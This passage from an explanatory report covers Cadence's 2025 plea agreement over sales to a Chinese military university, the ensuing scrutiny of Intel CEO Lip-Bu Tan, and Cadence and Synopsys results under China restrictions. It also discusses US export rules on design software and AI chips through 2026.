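Cadence announced the settlement in a notice to investors on the day it reported its quarterly results. Its statement, as quoted by EE Times, described what the company had done "since the conduct occurred". In the annual report, Cadence describes the case as "primarily involving sales initiated by a Cadence subsidiary", followed by a transfer of the technology to a third party. That description is accurate but omits the role of Cadence's own lawyer in the transfer. The company also warned that the settlements could expose it and its staff to inquiries by other governments, including China's.

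Cadence's general counsel, Marc Taxay, signed the plea agreement. Under its terms, nobody authorized to speak for Cadence, including Devgan, may publicly contradict the admitted facts. The company must also consult prosecutors before issuing a press release or holding a press conference about the agreement. When probation ends, the chief executive or another authorized officer must certify that Cadence has met its compliance obligations.

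Lip-Bu Tan was chief executive from January 2009 to December 2021, a period that includes the whole conspiracy, from February 2015 to April 2021. His successor, Devgan, was a senior executive during the conspiracy years. Only the download charges extend into the month when Devgan took over. Neither the criminal papers nor the BIS order names either man or states that Cadence's chief executive knew of the link between CSCC and NUDT. Both refer to unnamed senior executives, but provide no basis for identifying Tan or Devgan as one of them.

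Tan had become chief executive of the chipmaker Intel in March 2025. The plea led Republican senator Tom Cotton to write to Intel's chairman in early August, asking about Tan's investments in Chinese companies and whether the board had known about the subpoenas to Cadence when it hired him. On August 7 President Trump called on social media for Tan to resign immediately, alleging an unspecified conflict of interest. In a letter to Intel's staff the same day, Tan blamed misinformation about his past roles and said he had always kept to the highest legal and ethical standards. Trump praised Tan's career after the two met at the White House on August 11.

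Cotton had reason to ask what Intel's board knew, since the sales took place while Tan ran Cadence. The settlement documents establish the company's guilt but contain no finding that Tan knew of the scheme.

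## July 2025 to December 2026: China business and statements on AI chip controls

Cadence reported its results for April to June on July 28, 2025, the day it announced its plea agreement. The May 2025 restriction had covered 39 of the quarter's 91 days, yet revenue grew 20 percent from a year earlier. Synopsys reported much worse results on September 9. Ghazi blamed them partly on China, and the company's shares fell about 35 percent the next day.

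### Cadence grows despite lower sales in China

Cadence (2025) publishes China's share of its revenue for each quarter, which gives an approximate dollar figure:

| Quarter | Total revenue | China's share | Revenue from China (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March 2024 | $1,009 million | 12% | $121 million |
| April–June 2024 | $1,061 million | 12% | $127 million |
| January–March 2025 | $1,242 million | 11% | $137 million |
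| April–June 2025 | $1,275 million | 9% | $115 million |

Cadence rounds the percentages, so each figure in the last column could be wrong by about $6 million. Revenue from China fell by roughly $22 million between the first and second quarters of 2025. If it had stopped on May 23, the fall would have been nearer $60 million. Cadence either kept selling products that the BIS letter did not cover or had delivered a lot before the letter arrived.

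Cadence's chief financial officer, John Wall, said on the *CDNS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that strength in other regions had more than made up for the restriction. He also said that Cadence had to remove a number of Chinese orders from its backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet counted as revenue, because the restriction was still in force on June 30. The reported backlog of $6.4 billion would have been higher if BIS had withdrawn its letter a few days earlier. When an analyst asked how much higher, Wall did not give a figure.

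Cadence raised its 2025 revenue forecast by about $50 million, to between $5.21 billion and $5.27 billion. Wall credited the increase to demand in all regions. He said neither the old forecast nor the new one allowed for the restriction, because the old one was made before it was imposed and the new one after it was withdrawn. He had previously expected Chinese revenue to be flat for the year and now thought it would rise slightly.

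### Synopsys falls short in design IP

Synopsys had revenue of $1.74 billion for May to July, up 14 percent, including about two weeks of sales from Ansys (Synopsys, 2025). But design IP revenue fell 8 percent to $428 million. Ghazi said that deals the company had expected "did not materialize", and gave three reasons.

He began with China, where the export restrictions had disrupted new chip projects. The restrictions had lasted only six weeks, he said (34 days for Synopsys), but customers remained unsure whether to sign multi-year contracts with the company. He described their concern: "If they start an investment in a chip, can they finish it?"

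The next reason involved a major foundry customer. Synopsys had spent heavily on adapting its IP to that customer's manufacturing process and expected to earn the money back in the second half of 2025, but it did not. Ghazi also admitted that Synopsys had made poor choices about what to develop. For example, it had put engineers on IP for AI in small devices, which delayed some of its data center products.

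Ruben Roy, an analyst at Stifel, asked how much each problem had contributed. Ghazi answered that China and the foundry customer were the primary causes, but gave no dollar amounts for either. He told another analyst that the plan for IP had been aggressive, after 24 percent growth the year before, and that "there were signals that were missed in the forecast". He had gone to China six times during the quarter to work on the Ansys purchase.

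Ghazi expected a "muted" year for IP in fiscal 2026 and planned to cut about 10 percent of Synopsys's jobs by the end of that fiscal year. The company now forecast fiscal 2025 revenue of $7.03 billion to $7.06 billion, which was more than it had forecast in May, before it included Ansys.

Synopsys shares had their worst single-day fall on record on September 10, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suffers Worst Rout Ever After Trade War Hits Sales* (2025). The headline puts more of the blame on the trade war than Ghazi did.

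### How much the 34-day restriction can explain

Lee Simpson of Morgan Stanley estimated on the call, using what he called "simplistic mathematics", that Synopsys's design IP revenue was about $120 million below expectations. On that estimate, expected IP revenue for the quarter was around $548 million. The restriction covered 34 days, or 37 percent, of that quarter.

Synopsys did not say how much of its IP revenue came from China. If the share was 16 percent, as it was for the whole company in fiscal 2024, Chinese customers would have brought in about $88 million over the quarter. A complete stop for 34 days would then have cost Synopsys about $33 million, a little over a quarter of the shortfall. The 34 days alone could explain the whole shortfall only if China accounted for nearly 60 percent of the expected IP revenue.

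This estimate assumes that sales come in evenly, which they do not. Losing one large contract due in June could cost far more than a month's average revenue. But Synopsys had resumed some IP sales in China by early June, so its sales there did not stop completely for the full 34 days.

Ghazi argued that the damage outlasted the restriction. This is plausible because a customer buys IP when it starts a chip, and it is unlikely to start one if it might lose access to the design software halfway through. This could also explain why the shortfall appeared in IP even though the BIS letter was mainly about software. Revenue in the segment that contains the software grew 23 percent, or about 15 percent without Ansys, although strong hardware sales account for part of that growth.

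Still, two pieces of evidence suggest that China was the smaller part of the problem. Chief financial officer Shelagh Glaser said Synopsys's business in China had improved from the previous quarter, when there was no restriction. Two weeks of Ansys sales may have helped a little. Cadence's IP revenue grew more than 25 percent in a quarter when it was under a restriction with the same terms. Simpson said nobody had seen such weakness elsewhere.

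Foundries probably explain more of the difference between the two companies. Devgan told analysts in July that at least four companies now offered advanced manufacturing (TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Japan's Rapidus) and that their need for IP was one reason for Cadence's growth. Cadence had just won a large IP order from a newer foundry. Synopsys had invested in the same kind of work for its foundry customer but had not yet seen a return.

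Synopsys had agreed to sell two businesses, its Optical Solutions Group and Ansys's PowerArtist, in connection with the merger. In September China's regulator had yet to approve the buyer, and Glaser said the delay was holding up the full integration of Ansys.

### Forecasts for investors and positions on policy

When the two chief executives discussed export controls on these calls, they mostly talked about revenue. Asked what share of Cadence's business China should make up in the long run, Devgan said it would be "similar or maybe a little down", because other regions were growing faster. On the plea agreement, he said that Cadence had improved its compliance and would keep adapting to "evolving trade restrictions". He did not say in either statement whether he agreed with the restrictions or thought the United States should sell AI chips or design software to China.

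Wall, Cadence's finance chief, called the export control environment "dynamic" and said the company's forecast assumed the rules would stay much the same. Asked how much the China business might have grown without the restriction, he said this was very hard to work out, but he took comfort that "the restrictions came and they went". Devgan did not add a view on policy.

Ghazi's account of customers' doubts comes closest to an argument about policy. If it is right, American suppliers can lose business for years after even a short restriction, which is a reason not to use one as a bargaining tool. But Ghazi was explaining a bad quarter to investors, who would probably rather hear that government restrictions caused it than that the company planned badly. He did not ask the government to change anything. His interview with Stratechery did not cover the subject either, because China regulation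 was excluded by request.

SEMI, the semiconductor industry association to which the ESD Alliance belongs, has the clearest position. It asks for export controls that are narrow and that allied countries adopt together. A broad American control on design software reduces American firms' sales, and if other countries do not join in, foreign suppliers can take over the customers. But SEMI represents many kinds of company, including makers of manufacturing equipment, so its position is not evidence of what Ghazi or Devgan thinks about AI chips.

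Controls on design software directly reduce Synopsys's and Cadence's sales, but the commercial effect of controls on finished AI chips is less clear. Chip controls could increase demand for design tools and IP by encouraging Chinese companies to design their own chips, but both firms also sell to the American chip designers that lose Chinese customers under such controls. A chief executive could reasonably oppose controls on design software and be fairly relaxed about controls on AI chips.

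### The threat to "critical software" and the rule on affiliates

The US nearly used design software as a bargaining tool again in the fall of 2025. On October 10, after China widened its export controls on rare earths, President Trump threatened to impose a further 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software", both from November 1. He did not define the term, but it was broad enough to include EDA. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce when they met in South Korea on October 30, and the software controls did not take effect on November 1.

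The truce also affected a rule that BIS had published on September 30. Previously, a company owned by an organization named on the Entity List was not automatically subject to the same restrictions. The rule extended those restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed organizations, and did the same for listed military end users. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended the rule from November 10.

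The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but BIS extended it through January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule returns after that date unless BIS acts again.

This would require Synopsys and Cadence to trace the ownership of each Chinese customer as well as check its name against the list, because a company that isn't listed might belong to owners that are. That could be difficult, as Cadence's finance staff had tried for nine years to obtain accounts for CSCC without success. The suspension doesn't change the rules for organizations that are themselves on the list.

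### Rules on AI chips in 2026

The US both loosened and tightened its policy on AI chips in 2026. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to export certain chips to China and Macau.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19 and tightened the rules on chips outside China. It deals with Chinese companies that cannot import advanced AI chips but can rent time on them in another country. An exporter now needs a license if it knows the chips will go to a data center, in any country, that supplies a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those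 that online shops use to suggest products.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add up the capacity of data centers that work together as one. Operators that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

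The rule also requires a license for sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

Another part of the rule matters more to Synopsys and Cadence because it affects chip designers. When a foundry makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not approved or otherwise authorized, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip for data centers. The foundry or the packaging company must overcome that presumption to ship the chip without a license. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule leaves fewer ways to do this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. BIS wants more oversight of companies from certain countries that have their advanced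 chips made elsewhere.

In the earlier example, a Chinese company has a 5-nanometer phone processor made in Taiwan, which the control on advanced-node design software does not cover. The foundry may now find it harder to show that the processor is not an AI chip. If the company doubts that it will receive its chips, it has less reason to start the design or buy the tools and IP for it. Synopsys and Cadence could therefore lose business even though the rule adds no license requirement for their ordinary software. Morrison Foerster's list of items under the new data center control does not include 3D991, the software classification in the May 2025 letters.

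Designers can still apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for approved status. In an April 2026 rule, BIS moved the application deadline to December 31, 2026, and applicants may count as authorized for 180 days (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

The data center control could also affect design tools that run in the cloud, though probably not by much. The law firm Wiley writes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the new rule narrows but does not entirely overturn BIS's long-held position that using a program remotely on a vendor's American server is generally not an export. A vendor that hosted ordinary design tools for Chinese engineers would be unlikely to meet the threshold, which would take hundreds of advanced AI chips to reach. That could change as design tools rely more on such chips. Cadence already sells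 a simulation machine built around Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until January 19, 2027, so Synopsys, Cadence and their trade bodies can put their positions on record.

### GPT-Synopsys and Chinese AI labs

Synopsys has continued to look for business in China. In September 2026 it made an agreement with OpenAI on a product called GPT-Synopsys, and it has expressed interest in working with Chinese AI labs on similar tools, according to Nikkei Asia. This interest is a commercial plan and is little evidence of the company's view of AI chip controls.

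Whether Synopsys would need a license for such a partnership depends on who the lab is, what it designs and where the chips are made. If the affiliates rule returns in January, Synopsys would also need a license for partnerships with labs that are at least half owned by listed parties.
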